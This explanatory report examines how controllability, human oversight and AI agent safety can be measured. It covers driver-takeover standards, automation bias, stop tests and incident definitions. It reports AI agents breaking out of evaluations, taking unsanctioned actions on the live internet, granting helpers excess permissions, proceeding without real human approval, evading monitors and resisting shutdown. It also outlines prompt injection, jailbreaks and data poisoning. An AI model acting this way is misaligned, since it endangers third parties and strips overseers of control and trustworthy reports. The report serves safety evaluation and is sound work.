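A state is a stage of operation, such as "waiting for confirmation" or "third breaker open". TS 8200 recommends that each state be meaningful for the system's task, last long enough for people to test it, be visible to qualified staff through logs or similar tools, and be reachable through defined operations. It acknowledges that a deep-learning system may always have unidentified states, because developers can't determine all its possible outputs in advance. It classes uncertain states as unsafe.

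Safety is separate from success in this scheme. In one of the specification's examples, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the customer won't repay. The system has failed, but it hasn't entered an unsafe state. A system can also work as specified while in an unsafe state.

A control point is a part of the interface where a controller can act on the system, such as a switch or a software function. The span of control is the set of control points that a controller can use for a particular purpose. The engineer finishing a switching job by hand needs the commands for every breaker in the sequence, but may need only one button to stop the agent.

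A controller engages control when it takes over a set of control points, sometimes with a confirmation, and disengages when it releases them. A control transfer combines an engagement and a disengagement, and doesn't by itself correct anything. For example, when an AI agent hands control of breakers to an engineer, nobody is controlling the breakers if the agent disengages before the engineer has engaged, and both may give orders at once if the engineer engages first. A test of control transfer should therefore record any gap or overlap in control.

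During a transfer, the engineer may not know whether the agent's last order reached the breaker, and the agent may not know whether the engineer has accepted control. A system that fails to reach the intended state can return to its earlier one and try again, but this takes time and other resources. TS 8200 counts side effects as part of the cost of control and warns that some are irreversible. For example, closing a breaker again doesn't undo the effects of a power cut on a hospital's patients.

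The freely available part of TS 8200 sets no numerical limit. In the introduction, ISO/IEC asks for control transfer "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits", and in a note on stability it leaves the tolerance to business requirements. The free text ends early in clause 6, and ISO/IEC charges 159 Swiss francs for the full 34 pages. The paid part includes clause 7.3, about a page on controllability levels, and clause 9, on verification and validation. According to the table of contents, clause 9 covers functional and non-functional testing, validation and retrospective validation. Either clause could contain a numerical limit, but readers would have to buy the document to check.

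The original proposal for TS 8200, on the website of the British standards body BSI, described using external control to keep systems "within functional safety limits". The corresponding sentence in the published introduction leaves out those words. New Zealand and Canada have since adopted TS 8200 as a national document, but adoption alone doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

TS 8200 calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, but controllability alone does not ensure oversight. An agent's interface could show every state and all its control points could work, and the agent could still cause a blackout because the engineer was looking at another screen.

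### Controllability classes for drivers

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how controllable it is for the driver. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest.

| Controllability class | Share of drivers usually able to avoid harm |
|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general |
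| C1 | 99 per cent or more |
| C2 | 90 to 99 per cent |
| C3 | Less than 90 per cent |

The percentages come from an annex that gives guidance but sets no requirements. *Estimation of Controllability Based on Driver Behavior* (2014) therefore describes the classification as qualitative and notes that it has no specific method. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the driver in question is an average driver in suitable condition with standard training.

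The requirements on a vehicle are looser when drivers can control a hazard more easily. A potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving is rated ASIL D if its controllability class is C3, but ASIL C if the class is C2. The target for dangerous random hardware failures then loosens from below 10⁻⁸ per hour to below 10⁻⁷. Showing that drivers can cope therefore allows the electronics to fail ten times as often, and if the evidence for this is weak, the vehicle can be less safe than its rating suggests.

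More automation mostly removes this relief. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that hazards will rise to C3 from automation level 3, where the car drives itself in some conditions and the driver takes over on request. At higher levels, the person in the car may be unable to drive at all.

### What 20 passes out of 20 prove

A manufacturer can support a C2 rating by testing 20 ordinary drivers in a scenario, either in a simulator or on a test track. All 20 must avoid the harm. The method comes from a European industry code of practice for driver-assistance systems and counts as adequate evidence for C2 under ISO 26262.

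If only 85 per cent of all drivers could cope, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be 0.85²⁰, or 3.9 per cent. Twenty passes without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that more than 85 per cent can cope. The exact lower bound is 86 per cent, close to the 85 per cent given by the 3/*n* rule. One driver in seven could still crash, and the bound is below the 90 per cent at which class C2 begins.

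| Share of drivers to prove, at 95 per cent confidence | Drivers needed if none fails | Drivers needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 85 per cent | 19 | 30 |
| 90 per cent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 per cent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 per cent | 299 | 473 |

Like the grid agent's stop test, this one rejects many good designs. A car that 95 per cent of drivers can control has only a 36 per cent chance of 20 passes out of 20, and even one that 99 per cent can control would fail about one time in five. A manufacturer might be tempted to explain away the one driver who crashed, or to add more drivers until the proportion looks acceptable.

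*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a BMW study, advises against adding drivers after a disappointing result. It suggests planning for 59 from the start, which allows four failures and still supports the 85 per cent claim. The study also examines a US guideline on distracting displays that requires 21 of 24 participants to keep their glances within set limits. This appears to require about 85 per cent of the population to stay within the limits, but the result supports a claim of only about 70 per cent.

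Manufacturers rarely test 299 people for each scenario, so they often ask experts to judge whether a situation belongs in C1. Little evidence supports this shortcut. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* compared 15 experts with 49 ordinary participants in seven scenarios of partially automated driving. Galaske, Farid and Bengler's *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* reported no advantage for the experts in its own simulator study, and noted that the industry code sets no quantifiable requirements for an expert review.

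### Ten seconds to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads. The UK Government's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System* describes the technology as the first approved system designed to drive in place of the driver under certain conditions.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, typically slowing to a stop in its lane. The manoeuvre may start at once after a severe failure, but otherwise the car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand. At 130 kilometres an hour, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

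The ten-second requirement applies to the car. Regulation No. 157 doesn't set a share of drivers who must take over safely in that time, and some drivers take longer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested how long 26 drivers in a simulator took to resume control when there was no emergency. Drivers who had been reading took a median of 6 seconds, and the slowest took 21 seconds. They were free to take their time, so 21 seconds may overstate how long the slowest driver would need in an emergency.

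The type of warning can greatly affect how quickly drivers respond. The BMW study checked results from earlier experiments with 21 or 22 drivers against a seven-second limit for getting hands on the wheel. Everyone met the limit when the warning included a sound. When the warning was only visual, many did not, and the slowest 5 per cent took more than 20 seconds. A regulator who specified only the length of the transition period would overlook the effect of the warning type.

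A quick takeover can still end in a hazard. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) describes 50 simulated takeovers, of which 28 ended in a hazard. In 16 of those 28, the driver had taken over within 1.77 seconds, and in six of those 16 the driver had also misjudged the situation. The scenarios concern foreseeable misuse, so the 56 per cent hazard rate isn't an estimate of how often ordinary takeovers fail. But the 16 quick takeovers that ended in a hazard show why a test should record the outcome as well as the reaction time.

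Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and head movements. The industry's own code for automated driving, *CoP ADF* (2022) from the European car makers' research association EUCAR, is less specific. It includes yes-or-no questions on whether the system monitors the driver and whether a suitable mechanism deals with the risks of takeover requests. A developer could answer yes to both even if the monitor misses half of all drowsy drivers.

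### When the system does not ask for help

A system issues a transition demand only when it detects that a human must take over. Many AI errors trigger no demand because the system has no signal that its output is wrong. The human then has to notice the error unprompted, which is harder than responding to a demand.

Many rules treat a human in the loop as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and some military policies require human judgment over the use of force. For remotely controlled systems, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists the key requirements as a qualified operator, two-way communication links and monitoring information. An organisation can meet all of these requirements without knowing how often its operators catch an error.

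Experiments give good reason to doubt that people reliably notice when an automated system fails. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, its users responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97 per cent of the time. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to overlook events the system doesn't report, or to follow the system when it is wrong.

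Professional training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

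Training people to use AI may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 AI-trained doctors. Diagnostic accuracy was 85 per cent among those who saw sound advice from a language model, and 73 per cent among those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors worked on written cases, without the patients or colleagues who might have alerted them to a mistake.

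An AI system that rarely makes mistakes may also be harder to supervise. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target object, much as baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. If the grid company halved its agent's error rate, the engineer might therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors, which would reduce the expected gain in safety.

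Boredom and distraction add to the problem outside the laboratory. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking at a phone for much of the journey and looked up about a second before the impact. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention and also faulted Uber for not guarding against complacency among its operators.

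These results don't show that human oversight is useless. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In many of the tasks the human did not act as a supervisor, but the finding is still a strong reason to demand evidence before counting a particular human as a safeguard.

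### Designing and measuring oversight

Defenders of human oversight can reply that most of these failures come from poor design, and that organisations could measure how well their supervisors perform. The effect of adding a sound to the takeover warning supports them. So does Fleck and Mitroff's (2007) follow-up to the search experiments, which found that people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their previous answer. Many of the misses had been hasty responses. The grid agent could hold each order for 30 seconds to give the engineer time to reconsider.

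Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 participants. Measures such as asking people for their own decision first reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. Managers who adopt such a measure in a control room need to check that busy staff don't work around it.

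A useful measurement includes at least the detection rate, the time to intervene and the rate of wrongful overrides. If the grid agent issues about seven dangerous orders a year, as in the interlock example, an engineer who catches 90 per cent of them in time leaves fewer than one a year to take effect. If the same engineer also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the roughly 7,300 safe sequences, that adds about 146 interventions a year, each of which could leave the network in a worse state. The company would be safer without the engineer's interventions if more than about 4.5 per cent of these wrongful overrides caused harm as serious as a dangerous order.

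Real errors are too rare for the company to measure a detection rate from them, so it would have to plant some. Airports already do this with threat image projection, software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener responds. To show a 90 per cent detection rate with 95 per cent confidence, the grid company would need its engineers to catch all of 29 planted errors. The planted errors would have to stay rare, or they would make the engineers more alert than usual. At one per 100 sequences, the test would need 2,900 sequences, or 145 days of normal work. The company would also have to block the planted orders before they reached a real breaker.

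The 29 errors should also differ from one another and be spread across all the engineers on the rota because, as in the stop test, near-identical trials add little evidence. Published studies are often too small for this purpose. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a driving-simulator experiment in Delft, had 24 participants, whose similar backgrounds limit how far its results apply to other drivers. Even 24 successes out of 24 would show only that about 88 per cent of similar drivers could manage the task. The experiment's design is still worth copying because it compared what drivers said about their control with records of how they drove, and a supervisor's feeling of being in control isn't evidence of timely intervention.

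For driverless vehicles, Shinde and colleagues propose a similar record of transfers to an automatic fallback. It would include the time taken to detect a fault, start the fallback and reach a safe stop, along with where the vehicle stopped and the success rate with its confidence interval. Each claim would apply to a stated fault and set of conditions. They would also compare the fallback's designed and actual performance, because a plan to stop on the hard shoulder fails when the shoulder is blocked. The grid company could keep the same record for transfers to the engineer.

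### The four questions

Of these documents, only Regulation No. 157 makes a number on control transfer a condition of approval, and that number applies to the car.

| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | None with a figure in the free text | Clause 9, in the paid text | None in the free text; levels are in the paid text | Only if a law or contract requires it |
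| ISO 26262 controllability classes | Yes: share of drivers able to avoid harm | Yes: 20 drivers per scenario for C2, or expert judgment | 90 or 99 per cent, as guidance | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes: seconds between the transition demand and the minimum-risk manoeuvre | Yes: approval tests of the vehicle | At least ten seconds, except after a severe failure; no share of drivers | Yes, in countries that apply it |
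| EUCAR's code | No: yes/no questions | Partly: a test strategy that the developer chooses | The developer sets it | No |
| Shinde and colleagues' proposal | Yes: fallback times and success rate | Yes: deliberate faults, simulation or field data | Left open for each vehicle and set of conditions | No |

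## Stopping an AI agent and keeping it within its task

Regulation No. 157 covers one car and one driver, who is already sitting at the controls. An AI agent can take many actions in the ten seconds the car has to wait, run as hundreds of copies at once, and act through services its operator doesn't own. It can also do something outside its task without asking anyone to take over. The operator then has to notice the problem and stop every copy. Operators need test results that show how reliably this works.

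### Why taking over the controls isn't enough

According to MeriTalk, some of the more than 400 participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. For example, if an engineer took six seconds to stop a grid agent that sends one order a second, the agent would send six more orders that someone would have to check and perhaps reverse.

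An operator may also face far more agents than one person can handle. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its technical report of August 2026.

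Shutting down the computer that an agent runs on may not be enough either, because the agent can have access to many tools and connected services, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains. A switching order that the grid agent scheduled for midnight could still take effect after the agent had stopped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the company's flagship model, describes a similar case from a simulation. A user asked the model to set up an hourly helper for routine coding work. The model gave the helper broader permissions than the work required, and stopping the first agent wouldn't stop the helper.

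### What an operator can measure

| Quantity | Calculation | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Stop compliance | Stop commands that halt every copy within the time limit, divided by all stop commands | Testing a single idle agent |
| Time to stop | Time from the first unsafe action to the last effect of any copy | Starting the clock at the alert |
| Out-of-scope actions | Actions per run, and the share of runs with at least one | Reporting only one of the two |
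| Near-misses | Near-misses per run, with a record of what prevented harm | Treating better reporting as worse behaviour |
| Monitorability | Unsafe actions that a monitor detects, divided by all unsafe actions | Leaving out the unsafe actions that nobody found |

A stop test has to define what counts as stopped. IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting the power at once from bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. An abrupt stop between the third and fourth breakers could leave the grid in a worse state than completing the sequence would, so the grid company would need to specify a safe state as well as a time limit.

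Detecting that an AI agent needs to be stopped can take much longer than stopping it, and even a stop button that works in two seconds makes no difference until then. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

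The same article counts roughly 30 unauthorised acts by agents that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, and estimates that the true number is over 80. Neither number is a rate, because the number of runs is missing. Counts of near-misses have the same problem. If the grid company records ten dangerous orders blocked by its interlock in a month instead of two, the agent may have got worse or handled more sequences, or the logging may have improved.

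### The US definition of a control incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

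NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's means of human oversight or its explicit or implicit limits on the task. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

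The definition covers more than computer security. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of physical actuators, which would cover the grid agent opening a breaker outside its switching plan.

An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent opens a breaker because an attacker planted false instructions in a maintenance ticket, the agencies don't treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. The Mitiga co-founder calls this exclusion a blind spot. The distinction is still useful for measurement, because a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its task on its own need different remedies. But the harm to a hospital that loses power is the same, so an operator should count both kinds of incident.

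The agencies don't say when an uninstructed action becomes "significant", so two organisations could apply the definition to the same log and report different totals. They also ask each organisation to set up severity scoring for incidents and near-misses, while listing "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work.

OpenAI has its own severity scale, from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. An agent that cut off a hospital's power while trying to finish a task could therefore be rated 3, whereas a scale based on damage would give it the highest rating. Organisations' counts of severe incidents won't be comparable until they use the same scale.

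### Testing controls, shutting down and restarting

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that operators give agents clear task limits and only the access they need, build ways to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" their activity, and run incident drills. Operators should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in these controls, and should therefore have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them.

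The agencies add that operators should use AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems. Methods for critical systems are another area for future work. The grid company would therefore have to test its controls on a simulated network.

If monitors detect undesired activity, operators should automatically shut down affected runs and pause similar agents, according to the National Law Review's summary. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says shutdown policies should also cover failed controls and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering.

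Pausing all similar agents suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of switching sequences, one grid agent with 20 sequences a day would stop needlessly about once every five days. With 50 copies working on different parts of the network, there would be about ten false alarms a day, and each would pause all 50. A usable standard therefore needs a limit on false alarms as well as a minimum detection rate.

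Before restarting an agent, operators should rebuild its environment from verified versions and check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Someone then has to document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

A replay shows that the new controls catch one recorded sequence of actions. The agent may act differently next time, so the operator also needs fresh runs. If a fault appears in 8 per cent of runs and the repair did nothing, ten new runs would all be clean about 43 per cent of the time. The operator needs 36 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

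The agencies don't define "rapidly" in seconds. Starting or resuming work depends on whether senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, so two companies with the same test results could make opposite decisions. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response, but its road map has no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident in July 2026, while testing whether agents could break into a simulated network. To test the models' full abilities, AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

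AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The runs averaged 0.16 unsanctioned actions each, and 8.2 per cent of them included at least one. AISI tested seven models that behaved very differently, so the 122 runs were not independent trials of one system. If they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 8.2 per cent figure would be about 4 to 15 per cent. AISI attributed both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions to one run, so the other nine runs with such actions were by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

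| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent | 10 to 36 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent | 0.1 to 15 per cent |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent | 0 to 8 per cent |

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents used material it had left behind. Counting all nine Mythos 5 runs as one event would give two events in 114 trials, with an interval of about 0.2 to 6 per cent.

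The test conditions limit what the figures show about ordinary use. The public can't get these models with the filters off. The task was very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that it couldn't succeed without exceeding the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents did the same when they had the information to solve the task as intended. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

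The incident also shows that the measured time to stop depends on when the count starts. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days. A large group of agents can also do a lot in an hour. If 700 agents each acted once every ten seconds, they would take 252,000 actions.

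General security monitoring detected the activity. AISI had no real-time monitor for this evaluation, but it has since begun to introduce one and to tighten limits on internet access.

### Two models, opposite rankings

After these events, AISI developed a test in which language models simulate the internet and all the tools, so agents can't affect anything real. AISI again switched off the cyber filters and measured how often an agent completed an attack on out-of-scope software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

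OpenAI had published an earlier count from AISI's test, in which GPT-6 Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). With that many runs, chance can't explain the gap between 12 and 29.2 per cent. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different definitions of an attack, so they shouldn't be averaged.

In the 499 runs, the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope. When AISI ruled it out more explicitly, the count fell steeply, to 2 in 500, or 0.4 per cent. The upper limit of the 95 per cent interval is 1.4 per cent. Even at 0.4 per cent, a grid agent with 20 sequences a day would exceed its task about once a fortnight.

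Most of OpenAI's own tests put the same two models in the opposite order.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: blocked action | Retrying or getting round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5 per cent | 0 per cent |
| OpenAI: warnings | Pursuing the task by another route despite a restriction | 64 per cent | 19 per cent |
| OpenAI: planted target | Attacking infrastructure outside a very hard task | 55.4 per cent | 0 per cent |
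| OpenAI: office work, without a confirmation policy | Unintended outcomes such as unauthorised payments | 18.8 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| AISI: simulated internet | Completing an attack on out-of-scope software | 6.3 per cent | 29.2 per cent |

One possible reason is that AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as a tendency to exceed the task. A weaker model might try just as often but fail. The tests also cover different situations, and OpenAI warns that finding no failures on its planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. A buyer would choose GPT-6 Astra based on the first four rows alone, but GPT-5.6 Sol based on the last. The grid company would need a test based on its own work.

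Both sets of results may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding tasks, 9.6 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 2.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's showed signs of this. A model might keep to its limits because it is being observed, or ignore them because the setting seems artificial. AISI considers this the main limitation of its own results.

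Asking a human for approval is a common safeguard, but it works only if the agent has to wait for a person to answer. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission (81 per cent) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27 per cent). In some of those cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

Testing each new model for rare failures can be expensive. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December test of a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The test measured how well the model could break into a simulated company, so it doesn't show how often the model acts outside its task. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 3,000 runs, the number in the grid agent's stop test, would cost about half a million dollars for each new version.

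### Whether models obey a shutdown

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has tested whether models let someone shut down the computer they are working on. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave 13 models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Results varied widely between models across more than 100,000 trials. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models prevented the shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials.

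In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind had objected that the models in Palisade's first results faced conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and another to allow the shutdown. When the two researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade's larger study also found that wording had a strong effect. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction to allow the shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where operators put their standing instructions, than in the user's message.

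The dispute matters for explaining the behaviour, but it matters less to an operator deciding whether to rely on a stop command. An agent that keeps switching breakers is just as dangerous whether the cause is an ambiguous prompt or something else. The grid company should therefore have a stop mechanism that doesn't depend on the model, such as one that cancels the agent's access at the control system. It could then measure separately how often the model stops on command and how often the mechanism works when the model doesn't stop.

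Palisade tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates it found can't be applied to their successors. Among OpenAI's tests of its 2026 models, the one with blocked actions is the closest to a shutdown test. It shows how a model responds when one action is blocked, and accepting that is a weaker requirement than stopping all work.

### How much a monitor catches

OpenAI measures monitorability by recall, the share of misbehaviour that a monitor detects. It compares monitors given only the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works), only its actions, or both. Its tests indicate that a monitor given only the actions could flag many highly destructive acts. Actions alone often aren't enough to detect deliberately poor work, because it may look like an honest mistake.

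GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models, and OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. The model sometimes succeeded in evading monitors when testers told it to. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, took this as a sign that researchers can't confidently control the model. OpenAI replies that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model is told to evade monitors, and that the model breaks restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with monitoring of all tool use.

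Lower monitorability makes that comparison with the predecessor harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model, and a monitor judged the results from the chain of thought. It flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs at severity 3 or above, against 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These counts include only the cases the monitor caught. If all the flags were correct, and the monitor detected 80 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's severe actions but less than about 37 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's, the newer model would have had more severe actions. OpenAI's tests don't establish a drop that large in ordinary coding work, but the example shows why a count of flags should be reported with the monitor's recall.

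Measuring recall requires cases the evaluator already knows are unsafe, like the errors the grid company would plant to test its engineers. The planted cases have to resemble what agents really do, which is difficult when the worst incidents involve behaviour nobody had seen before.

### The four questions

Evaluators can now put numbers on out-of-scope actions and shutdown compliance, but the US agencies haven't set a pass mark for either.

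| | Defined quantity? | Test procedure? | Pass mark? | Obligation before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | Partly: incidents and near-misses, but no rate or severity score | Partly: attacks on controls, drills and checks before a restart | None; senior leaders judge the risk | No |
| AISI's simulated internet test | Yes: share of runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | Yes | None | No |
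| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra | Yes: failure rates, severe flags per task and monitor recall | Yes, run mostly by OpenAI itself | None given with the results | Only under OpenAI's own rules, which require alignment tests before internal use |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Yes: share of trials in which the model prevents a shutdown | Yes | None | No |

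## Resistance to manipulation and theft

Security is harder to measure than reliability because an attacker chooses the conditions. Someone who wants a breaker opened won't submit a random maintenance ticket, so 3,000 random sequences without a failure are little evidence that the grid agent can withstand an attack.

An attacker can target the system's inputs, the model's weights or the agent's credentials. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let an agent use its tools. Each target needs its own test. Guarding the weights does not stop an attacker from putting false instructions in a ticket, and an outsider who steals the token for opening the breakers can use it even if the model ignores every false instruction.

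### Four kinds of attack on inputs

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025) provides a common vocabulary for these attacks. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

| Attack | Where it enters | What the attacker wants | Example on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Input to a finished model | A wrong classification, often from a very small change | A model reads an altered image of an open switch as closed |
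| Data poisoning | Training data | A model that performs badly, in general or on chosen inputs | The model learns from falsified switching records |
| Prompt injection | Text that a language model processes | A model that follows the attacker's instructions | A maintenance ticket contains a false order |
| Jailbreak | The user's own prompts | Help that the developer's restrictions forbid | A user gets advice on sabotaging a substation |

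Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker plants instructions in material that the system later reads, such as a ticket. The NIST taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection under three kinds of harm: loss of availability, integrity and privacy. A test that only checks whether a power-grid agent opens the wrong breaker would miss an attack that makes the agent reveal the network map.

The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but recommend testing defences against strong attackers who adapt to them. They do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

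In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning training data with about 250 malicious documents was enough to implant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so the 250 documents were a far smaller share of its data. This suggests that a limit on training data from untrusted sources should not be set as a percentage. However, the implanted behaviour was only to produce gibberish, and the result may not hold for more complex behaviours.

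### Attack success rate and the attacker's budget

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts that make a system do what it should not. It means little without the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

> 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of working at least once in 100 attempts.

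| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9.6 per cent | 63 per cent | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

If the grid company wants an attacker with 100 tickets to have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the success rate per ticket has to be below about one in 2,000. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes about 5,800 test attempts without a success, and the result covers only attacks like those in the test.

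Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, but an attacker may do worse if the system resists every attack in some situations and almost none in others. For example, if 1 per cent of the agent's tasks are always vulnerable and the rest never are, an attacker who can reach only one task gains nothing by repeating the attack.

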